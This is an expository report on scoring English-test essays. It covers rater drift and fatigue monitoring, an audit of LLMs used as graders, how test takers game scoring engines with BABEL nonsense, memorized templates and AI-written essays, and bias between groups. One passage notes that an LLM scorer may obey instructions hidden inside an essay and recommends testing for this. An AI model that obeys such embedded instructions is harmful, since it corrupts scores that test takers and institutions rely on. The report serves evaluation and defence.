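Some universities also set a minimum for a single skill, which increases the effect of measurement error. The standard error for TOEFL Writing is 0.36 on a scale from 1 to 6. If errors follow a bell curve, an applicant whose true level is exactly 4.5 will score 4 or lower about one time in four. A separate writing minimum also increases the effect of any bias in the writing engine, as the PTE weights show. Using only the overall score would reduce both problems, but a very weak writer could then be admitted because of high scores in other skills.

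Some immigration systems use PTE Academic, although it is scored mainly by machine. Pearson offers a version for UK visas, with a number that lets the government verify the result, and sends scores directly to the Australian and New Zealand immigration authorities at the applicant's request. Duolingo's test is less established in immigration. A study organized by the Centre for Canadian Language Benchmarks concluded that its scores could inform Canadian immigration decisions, but that conclusion is not a decision by the Canadian government to accept the test.

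Universities that accept the TOEFL must now decide what to do with the minimum scores they set for the old test. Until January 2028, ETS will print a comparable score on the old 0 to 120 scale next to the new one, so an admissions office can leave its requirement unchanged. Ren and Blackhurst warn against using older tables to convert TOEFL scores to those of other tests, because the new TOEFL measures different skills. Their employer has an obvious interest here too, but the warning is sound. A conversion can match scores so that the same share of people reach each level on both tests, but this doesn't show that someone who writes a good email in seven minutes can also write a good essay from sources.

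## Watching raters and engines for drift and fatigue

A minimum score means little if the same essay would earn a 4 in March and a 3.5 in October. Raters can become more severe or more lenient over time, and they get tired. An engine like e-rater gives an essay the same score every time until someone changes the engine, but a new version can shift everyone's scores at once. A testing program that uses both can check each against the other, as McCaffrey and colleagues recommend. The program also needs some essays whose correct scores experts have already agreed on.

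### Monitoring raters without an engine

A calibration test shows whether a rater can apply the rubric at the start of a shift. To check whether the rater still applies it correctly later, programs mix pre-scored essays into the queue, where they look like any others. McCaffrey and colleagues describe one program with experienced raters in which about every 20th response was pre-scored. Another program, which scored only occasionally, used every 10th. Supervisors also reread some of each rater's work, concentrating on raters who do badly on the pre-scored responses. In the program with experienced raters, they reread at least one or two responses per rater each session. A rater who falls below the standard gets more training or stops scoring, and the program may replace the scores that rater has already given.

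These methods reveal little about one rater on one day. If one essay in 20 is pre-scored, a rater who reads 120 essays in a day sees only six pre-scored ones, and some essays are much harder to score than others. Palermo's *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) analyzed 644,670 scores that 1,329 raters gave to pre-scored answers on state tests in 2017. Differences among the answers accounted for 22 percent of the variation in accuracy, and differences among the raters for only about 3 percent. A good rater can therefore appear inaccurate on a given day just because the six pre-scored essays were hard to score.

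Palermo found no overall change in accuracy over the weeks of scoring, although individual raters varied from day to day. The responses were short answers scored from 0 to 2, so the finding may not hold for essays. Palermo also measured the size of each error but not its direction, so raters could have shifted from slightly too lenient to slightly too severe without any change in measured accuracy.

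To detect a shift like that, a program can have its current raters rescore old essays. Every year, one program that McCaffrey and colleagues describe mixed responses from 2,000 earlier test takers in with new ones. If the responses that had originally received a particular score now averaged more than 0.25 points away from it, the program investigated.

This rule can raise false alarms at the ends of the scale. Some essays got the top score because they were lucky in their first rater, so top-scoring essays will average lower on a second reading even if standards have not changed. If the average essay gets a 3 and raters correlate at 0.8, essays that first got a 5 will average 3 + 0.8 × 2, or 4.6, on a second reading. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, show that the choice of essays to rescore can by itself make raters look more severe,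 more lenient or unchanged. To solve this, they take essays with the same first score and compare the new scores with the second scores that other raters gave when the essays were originally scored. If those earlier second scores also averaged 4.6, a new average of 4.6 is not a sign of drift.

Drift in a whole group of raters may be small in well-run programs. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarizes an analysis of a multi-state test from 2016 to 2018. Essay raters became slightly more severe on some qualities and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect of drift on students' results was less than one point, on scales 432 to 582 points wide. But the tests contain much more than an essay, so the same drift would matter more to a separately reported writing score.

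### Calibration, breaks and long shifts

ETS has tested whether GRE raters need to calibrate every day. In *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019) had 46 experienced raters each score up to 630 essays from one of the two prompt types. The effect of calibrating on the first day lasted through at least three days of scoring. Wendler and colleagues conclude that less frequent calibration is unlikely to reduce accuracy, though the mix of scores in the study may not have matched what raters normally see. Daily calibration is also meant to keep out any rater who cannot score accurately that day, and it is hard to tell from an average over 46 raters how often that happens.

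Time away from scoring seems to matter more. Finn, Wendler and colleagues (2018), in *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?*, found that GRE raters were less accurate in live scoring the more days they had been away. The two results are compatible, since raters probably start to forget a rubric only when they stop using it. They suggest scheduling calibration by the length of a rater's break. Someone who scored yesterday may not need it, but someone returning after several weeks probably does.

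The best experiment on rater fatigue, *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014), used speech rather than essays. It compared 72 raters on four schedules, which differed in shift length and in how long raters worked without a break. The raters scored about 14,000 recorded answers to TOEFL speaking tasks, including 5,446 with known scores. Those with shorter shifts or shorter sessions were on average more accurate, consistent and productive. The best schedule was a six-hour shift divided into three two-hour sessions. Reading essays may tire people at a different rate, but frequent breaks are a simple precaution.

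In Palermo's data, evening raters' errors were on average 0.012 points larger than day raters', a very small difference even on a two-point scale. The evening shift lasted 3.75 hours and the day shift 6.5, so longer hours on the shift can't explain the difference. Evening raters may have arrived tired from other work, or different kinds of people may have chosen that shift.

### What a machine score on every essay adds

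When every essay gets a machine score, as under the GRE's check procedure, a testing program can compare a rater's scores with the engine's on everything the rater reads. The engine's scores don't have to be accurate. If they are 0.2 points too high all day, that error cancels out when the program compares the gap between the rater's and engine's scores in the morning with the gap in the afternoon.

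The program can estimate a rater's severity much more precisely with the engine's scores than with a few pre-scored essays. Suppose that a rater's scores differ from the experts' with a standard deviation of 0.5, and from the engine's with a standard deviation of 0.6. With six pre-scored essays, the program can estimate the rater's average severity for the day with a standard error of 0.5/√6, or 0.20. With the engine's scores on 120 essays, it can estimate the rater's severity relative to the engine with a standard error of 0.6/√120, or 0.055. It would need about 83 pre-scored essays, or 14 days' worth, to match that precision.

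Now suppose that the rater's score minus the engine's averages +0.05 over 60 morning essays and −0.25 over 60 afternoon essays. The change is −0.30, and its standard error is

0.6 × √(1/60 + 1/60) = 0.11

The change is therefore about 2.7 standard errors, and a steady rater would show a change that large by chance about 0.6 percent of the time.

That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a large program runs the same test on many people. If it tests 200 steady raters every day at the 5 percent level, it will flag about 10 of them each day by chance. Even a change of 2.7 standard errors will occur about once a day. A supervisor who treats every flag as a sign of fatigue will mostly be correcting people who have done nothing wrong.

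ETS researchers have studied how to monitor both kinds of score routinely. Wang and von Davier (2014), in *Monitoring of Scoring Using the e-rater Automated Scoring System and Human Raters*, propose several methods for essays, and Wang, Zechner and Sun (2018), in *Monitoring the Performance of Human and Automated Scores for Spoken Responses*, deal with speech. One standard tool is the Shewhart chart, which plots an average over time and signals when it crosses a limit, usually three standard errors from its normal level. The stricter limit reduces false alarms but misses more real changes. For the rater above, assuming the true change is 0.30 every afternoon, the rules compare as follows:

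| Rule for flagging a rater | False alarms per check among 200 steady raters | Chance of flagging the real change |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1.96 standard errors on one day | 10 | 78% |
| More than 3 standard errors on one day | 0.5 | 40% |
| More than 1.96 standard errors, in the same direction, on two days running | 0.25 | 61% |
| More than 3 standard errors with two days' essays pooled | 0.5 | 81% |

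Waiting a second day and pooling the essays catches slightly more real changes than the 5 percent rule, with a twentieth of the false alarms. But the delay allows another afternoon of scores that may be too low. A program could avoid most of this problem by using the 5 percent rule to decide whose work a supervisor rereads, and the stricter two-day rule to decide who stops scoring.

### When the gap changes but the rater has not

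A real change in the gap can have other causes, such as a different mix of essays in the afternoon. If the engine overrates long essays by 0.6 points, and long essays make up 20 percent of the morning's work and 70 percent of the afternoon's, the gap will fall by 0.30 even if the rater is perfectly steady. Assigning essays at random from the whole day's pool prevents most of this, but a program that scores essays as they arrive may get one region's in the morning and another's in the afternoon.

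Someone may also have installed a new version of the engine at lunchtime. If the new version is 0.30 points more generous, every rater will suddenly look more severe. Three comparisons help to separate these causes:

| Cause of the fall in the gap | Other raters' gaps | This rater's scores on pre-scored essays | Engine's scores on a fixed set of essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater became more severe | Unchanged | Fall | Unchanged |
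| The afternoon had more essays that the engine overrates | Fall, if the others got the same mix | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| A new engine version is more generous | Fall | Unchanged | Rise |

The pre-scored essays in one afternoon are too few to show whether a rater's scoring has changed since the morning. A supervisor can find out sooner by rereading a shuffled sample of the rater's morning and afternoon essays, without knowing when each was scored or what score it got.

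A program has more trouble noticing when it has trained its engine on scores that had already drifted. This could happen in Texas, which retrains its engine on each spring's human scores. Suppose the raters were 0.3 points too lenient when the program trained the engine. If better calibration later brings them back to the rubric, they will all look 0.3 points too severe compared with the engine, even though they are now accurate. The program can detect this only with essays whose scores experts settled before the drift began.

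### An audit of LLMs as raters

An LLM that a testing program rents from another company may be much less consistent than an engine like e-rater. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 12 models from four companies, using the methods that testing programs apply to human raters. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data, although the only evidence of this timing is the author's own files.

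Each of the 12 models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times using a written rubric. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays by American students. On ENEM's scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 below. Yet all 12 had similar correlations with the human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56, so someone choosing a model by its correlation could not have told how severe it was.

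The English essays each had two trained human raters, whose average scores differed by about 1 percent of the scale, while the 11 models' averages spread over 15 to 33 percent. A group of 11 tends to have a wider range than a pair, but after adjusting for this, the models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters'.

*Judging the Judges*, a conference paper from April 2026, found that an LLM closely matched a human expert's overall severity. This is consistent with the audit, in which one model was only 23 points from the human average. A program therefore has to measure the severity of the particular model it plans to use.

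The audit also looked for halo, the tendency to let one general impression influence separate scores for traits such as ideas and grammar. The planned comparison suggested that the models had at least as much halo as trained people, but the models and people had scored different essays using different rubrics. When Sunkavalli compared them on the same essays and rubrics, no model showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. Sunkavalli considers the question open. Asking for each score in a separate request roughly halved the halo, so programs that report separate scores could try this simple remedy.

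The models were consistent with themselves, and nine of the 12 reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single reading, while the others needed two. But averaging repeated readings makes a severe model's scores more stable without making them less severe. Correcting each model's average severity with 100 human-scored essays helped more, though it reduced the typical error only from 191 points to 160. With a pass mark of 600, the correction reduced the share of all essays that one severe model wrongly failed from 56 percent to 10 percent, but the model then wrongly passed another 16 percent.

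These error rates are a poor guide to current engines. Newer models have replaced those in the audit, and the audit's limit on the length of answers left them no room to reason before giving a score. The ENEM scores also came from websites that correct practice essays, so they are a rough standard. The changes in QWK in the table below depend on that standard, but the shifts in average score do not, because both versions scored the same essays:

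| Change of model | Shift in average score (out of 1,000) | Change in QWK (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.13 to −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.12 to +0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | −0.01 to +0.03 |

All five shifts were too large to be due to chance. One update to Claude Sonnet made it more lenient and the next made it much more severe, so a testing program can't predict the effect of one update from the effect of the last. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would have seen its scores fall by 133 points with no change in its students' writing.

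Agreement with human scores changed clearly in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that updates would change severity and leave agreement about the same. A program that tracks QWK would therefore notice some updates, but QWK doesn't show whether the new version is more severe or more lenient.

### Changes in the instructions

An LLM's scores can also shift when someone rewrites its instructions, even if the model stays the same. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, using 153 essays from the three-university project described earlier. Their 27 versions of the instructions varied how much of the rubric the model was given, what it was told about the usual spread of marks, and how it was to arrive at a mark.

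The part of the instructions that mattered most depended on the model. The amount of rubric detail explained 57 percent of the variation in Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy across the 27 versions. For GPT-5.4, the method of arriving at a mark explained 35 percent. For Claude Opus 4.6, the method explained 32 percent and the information about marks 24 percent. These figures are imprecise because there were only 27 versions per model, but one set of instructions seems unlikely to suit every model.

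Corsi and colleagues report that the best and worst set-ups at each university differed by about 4 to 5 marks in typical error. The worst were less accurate than giving every essay the average mark. This gap overstates the effect of wording, because the best and worst results came from different models at all three universities, and because the researchers picked the extremes using the same essays on which they measured them. The instructions explained 2 percent or less of the variation in individual essays' marks. Rewording them will rarely give a weak essay a strong mark, but it can move a whole class by two or three marks, which is enough to matter near a grade boundary.

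The audit found a similar problem when Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubrics. The models' order from lenient to severe changed considerably with the English paraphrase, though it stayed nearly the same with the Portuguese one. A testing program should therefore treat any rewording of the rubric as a new version of the engine, even if the meaning seems the same.

### What to freeze and what to recheck

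A program that scores with an LLM should freeze everything that can affect a score: the exact model version, the instructions and rubric, any sample essays, the settings, and the rules that turn the model's output into a reported score. One of these settings, temperature, controls how much randomness the model uses. In the audit, it caused 38 to 100 percent of the variation between a model's repeated readings of an essay.

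A testing program may not be able to freeze a model that another company runs. Partway through the audit, Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable to accounts like Sunkavalli's, so it never scored the English essays. A program can keep its own copy of an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download. Otherwise, it should test a replacement well before it needs one, and save the old model's scores on a fixed set of essays while that model is still available.

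The program should then rescore that fixed set regularly, and again after any change. The number of essays it needs depends on the smallest shift it wants to catch. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift at the 5 percent level,

number of essays ≈ (2.8 × standard deviation of the changes on individual essays/smallest shift that matters)²

To detect an average shift of 0.1 points on a six-point scale, a program needs (2.8 × 0.5/0.1)², or 196, essays if the update's changes to individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. In the audit, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86 percent of the time, but the fifth, a 19-point shift, needed about 100.

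If the check finds a shift, the program should rescore all of that session's essays with one engine version, or adjust the new scores before comparing them with old ones. In the audit, an adjustment based on 100 human-scored essays removed, on average, almost all of the false 133-point decline. Any single adjustment would usually have been off by no more than 13 points.

A fixed set of essays can show changes in the engine, but not in how test takers write. If they start to write in a way that none of the fixed essays represents, the engine can pass every check and still score the new essays inaccurately. People have to score a random sample of current essays to detect this, as they do in Texas.

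## Essays written to win marks from the engine

Some test takers deliberately change how they write to suit the engine. Testing organizations call a strategy gaming when it raises the score without showing more of the skill the test is meant to measure.

### How length and rare words earn credit

Length is a typical prox, in Page's sense. People who write well tend to write more in a timed test, so a feature-based engine gives length some weight. It gives the same weight to length added for its own sake. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, compares such features to a full home library, whose owner is probably well read but could have bought the books by the foot.

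Two e-rater features show how length enters the score. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, define "organization" as the logarithm of the number of discourse units (segments such as an introduction or a supporting point) and "development" as the logarithm of their average length. Adding the two gives

log(number of units) + log(average length) = log(total length)

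so if they had equal weights, together they would measure nothing but length. Someone who pasted in a second copy of the same essay would leave development unchanged and raise organization by log 2, or 0.69. That is twice the gap between the average human GRE essay in the study (2.11) and the average essay by OpenAI's GPT-4o (2.46).

E-rater measures vocabulary by word length and rarity. It would reward a memorized list of long words whether or not they fit the sentence, though a few such words may have little effect. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) describes an experiment in which ETS researchers replaced up to 5 percent of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. E-rater's score stayed the same for 80 to 90 percent of the essays. Perelman objects that 5 percent is only 10 words in a 200-word essay.

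### An invitation to fool e-rater

ETS investigated the problem years before it used e-rater on the GRE. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) asked writing experts for GRE essays that e-rater would score higher or lower than it should. Twenty-seven people, including students, linguistics professors and ETS's own writing specialists, sent in 63 essays. They had a description of how e-rater worked, including particular cue words it looked for. Two trained raters also scored each essay.

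The writers were much better at inflating scores than at lowering them. They expected e-rater to overrate 30 essays and were right about 26. They expected it to underrate 24 and were right about 10, which is no better than guessing. Six of the 26 inflated scores were only half a point too high, which could be ordinary disagreement. The other 20 were at least a point too high, including three that were too high by three points or more. The most effective trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times, either word for word or with a few changes. Rambling and faulty logic also worked if the essay used relevant words and complex sentences.

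The 2001 report warned about using e-rater alone to score a high-stakes test. The half-point threshold that ETS later chose for the GRE would have sent nearly all of the 20 badly overrated essays to a second rater. ETS also added e-rater's repetition flag and, as Wendler and Bridgeman report, a filter for essays that share few words with the prompt. Neither is designed to catch faulty logic. Repetitive essays now get no e-rater score, according to Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014), in *Stumping e-rater*.

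### BABEL and the reply from ETS

In 2014 Perelman, who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had long criticized automated scoring, built the BABEL Generator with three undergraduates. The program takes up to three keywords and writes nonsense in grammatical-looking paragraphs full of long, rare words. After four weekly meetings, they had a version whose output earned high scores from all four engines they could access.

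Perelman paid to submit BABEL essays to an ETS practice site, where e-rater scored them. The 38 essays got scores from 4 to 6, and 16 got a 6, the top score. One of those contains the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Fourteen of the 16 were 950 to 999 words, just under e-rater's limit, because Perelman had shuffled together paragraphs from two BABEL essays. This suggests that length helped, unless many of the lower-scoring essays were equally long. Perelman's web page *BABEL Generator* reports that another essay got a zero as off topic, with a warning that it was too long to score accurately.

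Test-takers can't run BABEL in an exam room, and on the real GRE a human rater would have read the essay too. Perelman accepts the first point but argues that students can learn the same tricks, and that teachers will have to teach padding and word lists if engines score important tests.

Cahill and colleagues replied for ETS with a much larger test, generating 106,239 BABEL essays for 100 prompts from three testing programs. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and flagged none of them. The 2016 version gave many more 3s on some tasks, but on one task, a summary of two sources for an English test, the scores did not change.

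The researchers then trained a classifier on e-rater's own features to tell BABEL essays from real ones with similar e-rater scores. It correctly classified all 41,260 essays held out from training. The task was easy because BABEL's vocabulary is so strange that one feature alone separates the two groups completely. The classifier would probably not flag a real essay with a dozen memorized words in it.

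*Developing An E-rater Advisory To Detect Babel-generated Essays* reports the results of running its classifier on 434,656 essays from actual tests. The classifier flagged 90, according to the table of results (the abstract gives 76, the count for one task). Human raters had given 89 of these a 1, a zero or no score, and the other a 2. ETS planned to build the classifier into e-rater and received a patent on the method in December 2023 (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2023).

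Perelman calls the detector a solution in search of a problem, since it catches essays that no student could submit. Cahill and colleagues partly agree. They write that an essay with only some nonsense in it would be harder to identify, and they tried a more general measure:

cohesion = average similarity in meaning between all pairs of content words in the essay

To calculate this measure, software represents each word as a list of numbers, learned from news articles, so that related words have similar lists. BABEL essays averaged between 0.092 and 0.096, depending on the task, and real essays between 0.103 and 0.135. The two groups barely overlapped on four of the five tasks, but they overlapped considerably on the summary task, where any cutoff that caught most BABEL essays would also flag many real ones.

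### Memorized shells and templates

A test taker who can't memorize BABEL prose for every prompt can still memorize a framework that fits most of them. ETS researchers call such language "shell". Madnani, Heilman and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying High-Level Organizational Elements in Argumentative Discourse*, define it as the words that organize an argument, such as "The argument states that", rather than the claims and evidence. Good writers use shell too, so a program can't simply penalize it. Shell is also hard to identify precisely. The best software found 67 percent of the words that an expert had marked as shell, and 56 percent of the words it picked were correct. A second person found 80 percent of the expert's words, and 69 percent of that person's picks were correct.

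Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013), in *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, applied a shell detector to more than 200,000 GRE essays and had some of them rescored. They found no evidence that shell had affected the original scores. The new scores were generally lower, which they attribute to leniency in the original scoring. This result is reassuring about the GRE's human raters but is little evidence about e-rater, because reported GRE scores at the time came from people. Perelman quotes ETS colleagues who expected e-rater to give well-written memorized text high scores, while human raters might mark it down if they recognized it.

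Templates are nearly complete essays with blanks for the topic, and a search for "PTE templates" turns up many. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025), a Pearson study, reproduces one whose opening contains the phrase "a colossal upsurge in the number of people believing that", followed by a blank.

Pearson's detector compares each response with a list of known templates and with the prompt, and counts the words that match neither. A classifier then uses these counts to decide whether the response is mostly template. Experts had labeled 55 of 106 test responses as heavily templated. The detector caught 32 of these, or 58 percent, and flagged none of the other 51. With so few responses, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. Before using a new version of the detector, Pearson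 has people check a sample of the responses that version flags, so that nobody loses marks unfairly.

People do not recognize templates reliably either. When two readers judged whether each of 4,000 responses contained any template language, they agreed on 77 percent (a kappa of only 0.45). Samant and colleagues explain that raters often give a template the benefit of the doubt the first time and recognize it only after seeing nearly the same words repeatedly. Software with a list of known templates has a clear advantage in spotting them. Raters are better at judging whether the response answers the question, and Pearson now has people score the content of every PTE essay.

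The detector also went out of date quickly. After each release, the share of responses it flagged jumped and then declined over the following months. The team suspected that test takers had switched to new templates, and confirmed it by looking at recent responses and social media, where forum users complained that the "algorithm had changed". Pearson responded by collecting templates online and developing ways to discover new ones automatically. Online videos now increasingly tell people to address the question, fill the blanks in a template with more than single words and check their grammar.

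*AutoESD* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes the system ETS uses to look for copied text on the TOEFL. The system measures how similar responses are to other texts and passes suspicious ones to human experts, fast enough not to delay scores.

### AI-generated essays and LLM scorers

AI has made polished prose with little thought behind it easy to produce. Zhong and colleagues had ten LLMs write 200 essays each on two GRE prompts. Expert GRE raters scored the essays without knowing that any came from an AI, and e-rater scored them separately. E-rater's average was higher for every model:

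| Model | Raters' average | E-rater's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 (2024) | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| Llama 1 13B (2023) | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

Human raters gave 78 percent of the oldest Llama model's essays a 2 or lower, while e-rater gave 79 percent of them a 4 or higher. The essays had about as many grammar errors as the human-written ones and fewer usage errors, so their errors gave e-rater little basis for lower scores. All ten models are now old, and current models write much better arguments, so the gap between human and e-rater scores may well be smaller for a new model.

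Hao (2026), a research director at ETS, gives its view in *AI-assisted Writing*, arguing that the results do not show a flaw in e-rater. Hao says that good grammar and organization usually went with good reasoning when only people wrote essays, and that AI has broken that link. This is a fair account of the cause, but Perelman had said the same about the features all along. Hao recommends that future engines give more weight to evidence and reasoning, and considers the problem most relevant to unsupervised writing. Supervision stops test-takers from using chatbots during the test, but they can still memorize an AI-written template beforehand.

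LLM scorers need separate tests because they do not depend on the same short list of features as earlier engines. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) takes up the question because earlier engines that matched trained raters often proved vulnerable to irrelevant features of a response. A testing program can check its own model with essays that raters have already scored. It adds empty or repeated sentences to some, pairs others with the wrong prompt, and scores them all again. Padding should not raise the score, and an off-topic essay should lose most of its marks. An LLM may also respond to instructions hidden in an essay, so a program should rule this out before relying on the scores.

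### One memorized essay in five roles

How much a test taker can gain depends on how the program uses the machine score. Suppose someone fills in a polished template with words from the prompt. The content deserves a 2 out of 6, but the engine gives the essay a 5. Rater A either recognizes the template and gives a 2, or misses it and gives a 4. If two scores are more than a point apart, the program calls in Rater B, who would give a 2.

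| Role of the machine score | Reported score if Rater A recognizes the template | Reported score if Rater A misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Check score | 2 | 4 |
| Contributory score | 3 | 4.5 |
| Machine-first, sent to Rater A | 2 | 4 |
| Machine-first, not sent to anyone | 5 | 5 |
| Sole score | 5 | 5 |
| Suggested grade, if the grader moves halfway | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Under check scoring, the engine's 5 does not count toward the result, but if Rater A misses the template and gives the essay a 4, the two scores are close enough that nobody else reads it. If the engine had given a 2, Rater B would have read the essay too. The essay gains two points because neither Rater A nor the engine detects the template, as can happen with any blind spot they share. The GRE's stricter half-point threshold would bring in Rater B here, but not if Rater A had also given a 5.

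In the contributory design, the engine's 5 raises the average even when both raters recognize the template. A program can prevent this by dropping a machine score that is far from the human scores, and Cahill and colleagues describe this as the usual practice in high-stakes tests. With the machine score dropped, the reported score would be 2. If Rater A missed the template, the reported score would still be 4.5, because no large gap would appear.

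Under machine-first scoring, the test taker keeps the engine's 5 unless the essay reaches a person. If the program sends a random 10 percent of essays to people, the chance of keeping the 5 is 90 percent. Routing essays by the engine's confidence may not help, since the engine can assign high confidence to a wrong score. The Texas condition codes target repetition, unfamiliar words and copying from the test materials, so a fluent template from elsewhere might trigger none of them. Adding a detector that catches 58 percent of heavily templated essays would reduce the chance of keeping the 5 from 90 to about 38 percent.

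When the engine's score is the only score, filters are the only protection against essays written to win marks from it. Such essays are less likely to succeed when the engine suggests a grade to a teacher, because the teacher reads the essay, though a high suggestion can still pull the teacher's grade up.

### False alarms and the extent of gaming

A false alarm does little harm if it only sends the essay to a human reader. The BABEL classifier flagged about one real essay in 4,800, so reading those essays adds almost no work. Cahill and colleagues suggest an automatic zero only where no human reader is available, for example on a practice site.

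Detectors for AI-generated text need more caution, even though their accuracy looks high. Zhong and colleagues trained a detector on GPT-4o essays and tested it on a set that was half human essays and half new essays from the same model. It caught 98.5 percent of the AI-generated essays and wrongly flagged about 1 percent of the human ones. If only 1 percent of 10,000 essays were AI-generated, the detector would correctly flag about 99 and wrongly flag another 99, so half the essays it flagged would be human-written. A human rater could still score each flagged essay fairly, but might not be able to tell from reading it who wrote it.

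Accuracy can also fall when the essay comes from an unfamiliar model. In *Effects of Generation Model on Detecting AI-generated Essays in a Writing Test*, Zu, Fauss and Li (2025) consider such essays likely in real use. Zhong and colleagues expect accuracy to fall when people revise the AI's text, too.

Nobody has published a good estimate of how common gaming is, though the rate clearly differs by type of gaming and by test. Generated nonsense is almost absent from real exams, but memorized text is a bigger problem. TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four* quotes an ETS report in which GRE raters found shell text prevalent in essays by test takers from China, particularly on the argument task. In Pearson's set of 4,000 responses, each of the two readers found some template language in about 71 percent. Samant and colleagues do not explain how Pearson chose the responses, so this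 figure should not be taken as the rate for the whole test. Some of the responses counted may also have contained only a stock phrase or two.

Pearson redacted the detection rates from its live test, and even those would have given only a rough idea of how many test takers use templates. A detector counts only the templates it can recognize, so a decline may mean that test takers have stopped using templates or that they have switched to ones it misses. To tell the difference, a testing program could have experts search a random sample of current responses, including those the detector has passed, for repeated wording.

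## Score differences between groups of test takers

An engine can also mis-score essays by people who are not trying to game it. If it gives too much credit for length, for example, it will favor any group whose members tend to write more. Statistics that combine all test takers can hide this.

### Gaps that cancel out

Suppose that two groups each write 1,000 essays, and that scores have a standard deviation of one point:

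| | Raters' average | Engine's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3.4 | 3.6 | +0.2 |
| Group B | 3.6 | 3.4 | −0.2 |
| Everyone | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

The overall SMD is 0. The two gaps add only 0.04 (0.2²) to the average squared difference between engine and rater, which lowers QWK by about 0.02. An engine that would otherwise have a QWK of 0.80 therefore has about 0.78 and passes every overall limit, even though it has reversed the order of the two groups.

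With an engine fitted by regression, this kind of canceling is built in. The fitting makes the engine's average equal the raters' average on the training essays, so for those essays

(share of A × gap for A) + (share of B × gap for B) = 0

If the engine overrates one group, it must underrate other test takers. When the overrated group is small, the average error for everyone else is too small to notice. For example, an engine that overrates 5 percent of test takers by 0.45 points underrates the rest by an average of only 0.02 points.

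These gaps are between two scores for the same essays, not between two groups' average scores. A difference in group averages does not by itself show that scoring is biased, because it may reflect unequal schooling or fewer years of learning English.

### The human score as a yardstick

Programs compare an engine's score differences between groups against human scores because raters apply the rubric directly and the engine is built to predict their scores. But raters can be biased too. Even if they know nothing about the writer, they may guess from certain errors that English is the writer's second language and score the essay more harshly than the rubric warrants.

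If raters score everyone in Group B 0.2 points too low, an engine that has learned the same bias will match them and pass a check that compares engine and human scores by group. An engine without the bias will score the group 0.2 points higher than the raters do and may fail the check. A gap between engine and human scores therefore doesn't show which are wrong.

When ETS evaluated e-rater for the GRE, its guidelines also called for checking how well the machine scores predicted an external measure for each group. If students in one group later earn better grades than their human scores predict, the raters may have been too severe with them, although the people who gave the grades may also be biased.

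### E-rater's gaps on the GRE

On average across prompts, e-rater's mean score differed from human raters' by only 0.01 standard deviations on issue essays and 0.02 on argument essays. For groups, ETS considered a difference of up to 0.05 desirable and up to 0.10 acceptable. Wendler and Bridgeman report substantial gaps for two groups. E-rater scored test takers from China up to 0.60 standard deviations higher than human raters did on issue essays, and African American test takers up to 0.18 lower on argument essays.

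*Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2014) examined differences between e-rater and human scores by gender, ethnicity and country. On issue essays, test takers from mainland China averaged 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from human raters. On argument essays, African American test takers averaged about 3.1 from e-rater and 3.3 from human raters. Correlations did not show such gaps because they ignore differences in severity. In every US gender and ethnic group, e-rater's issue scores correlated more strongly with a human rater's scores than a second human rater's did.

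The gap between e-rater and human scores was much larger for mainland China than for other Asian countries, or even Taiwan, which shares the language. This puzzled the researchers, who suggested that coaching schools on the mainland teach students to memorize long passages of generic, grammatical text, which human raters mark down and e-rater does not detect. The gap was smaller on argument essays, which they took as support for this explanation, since generic text is harder to fit into a critique of a particular argument.

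That support is weak. The ETS report quoted in the last section found memorized shell text in Chinese test takers' essays, particularly on the argument task. E-rater also tended to inflate TOEFL essay scores for students from Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong, according to a 2012 study described by The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet. Memorized text may well be part of the cause, but coaching in mainland China cannot explain the inflated scores of students from those three places.

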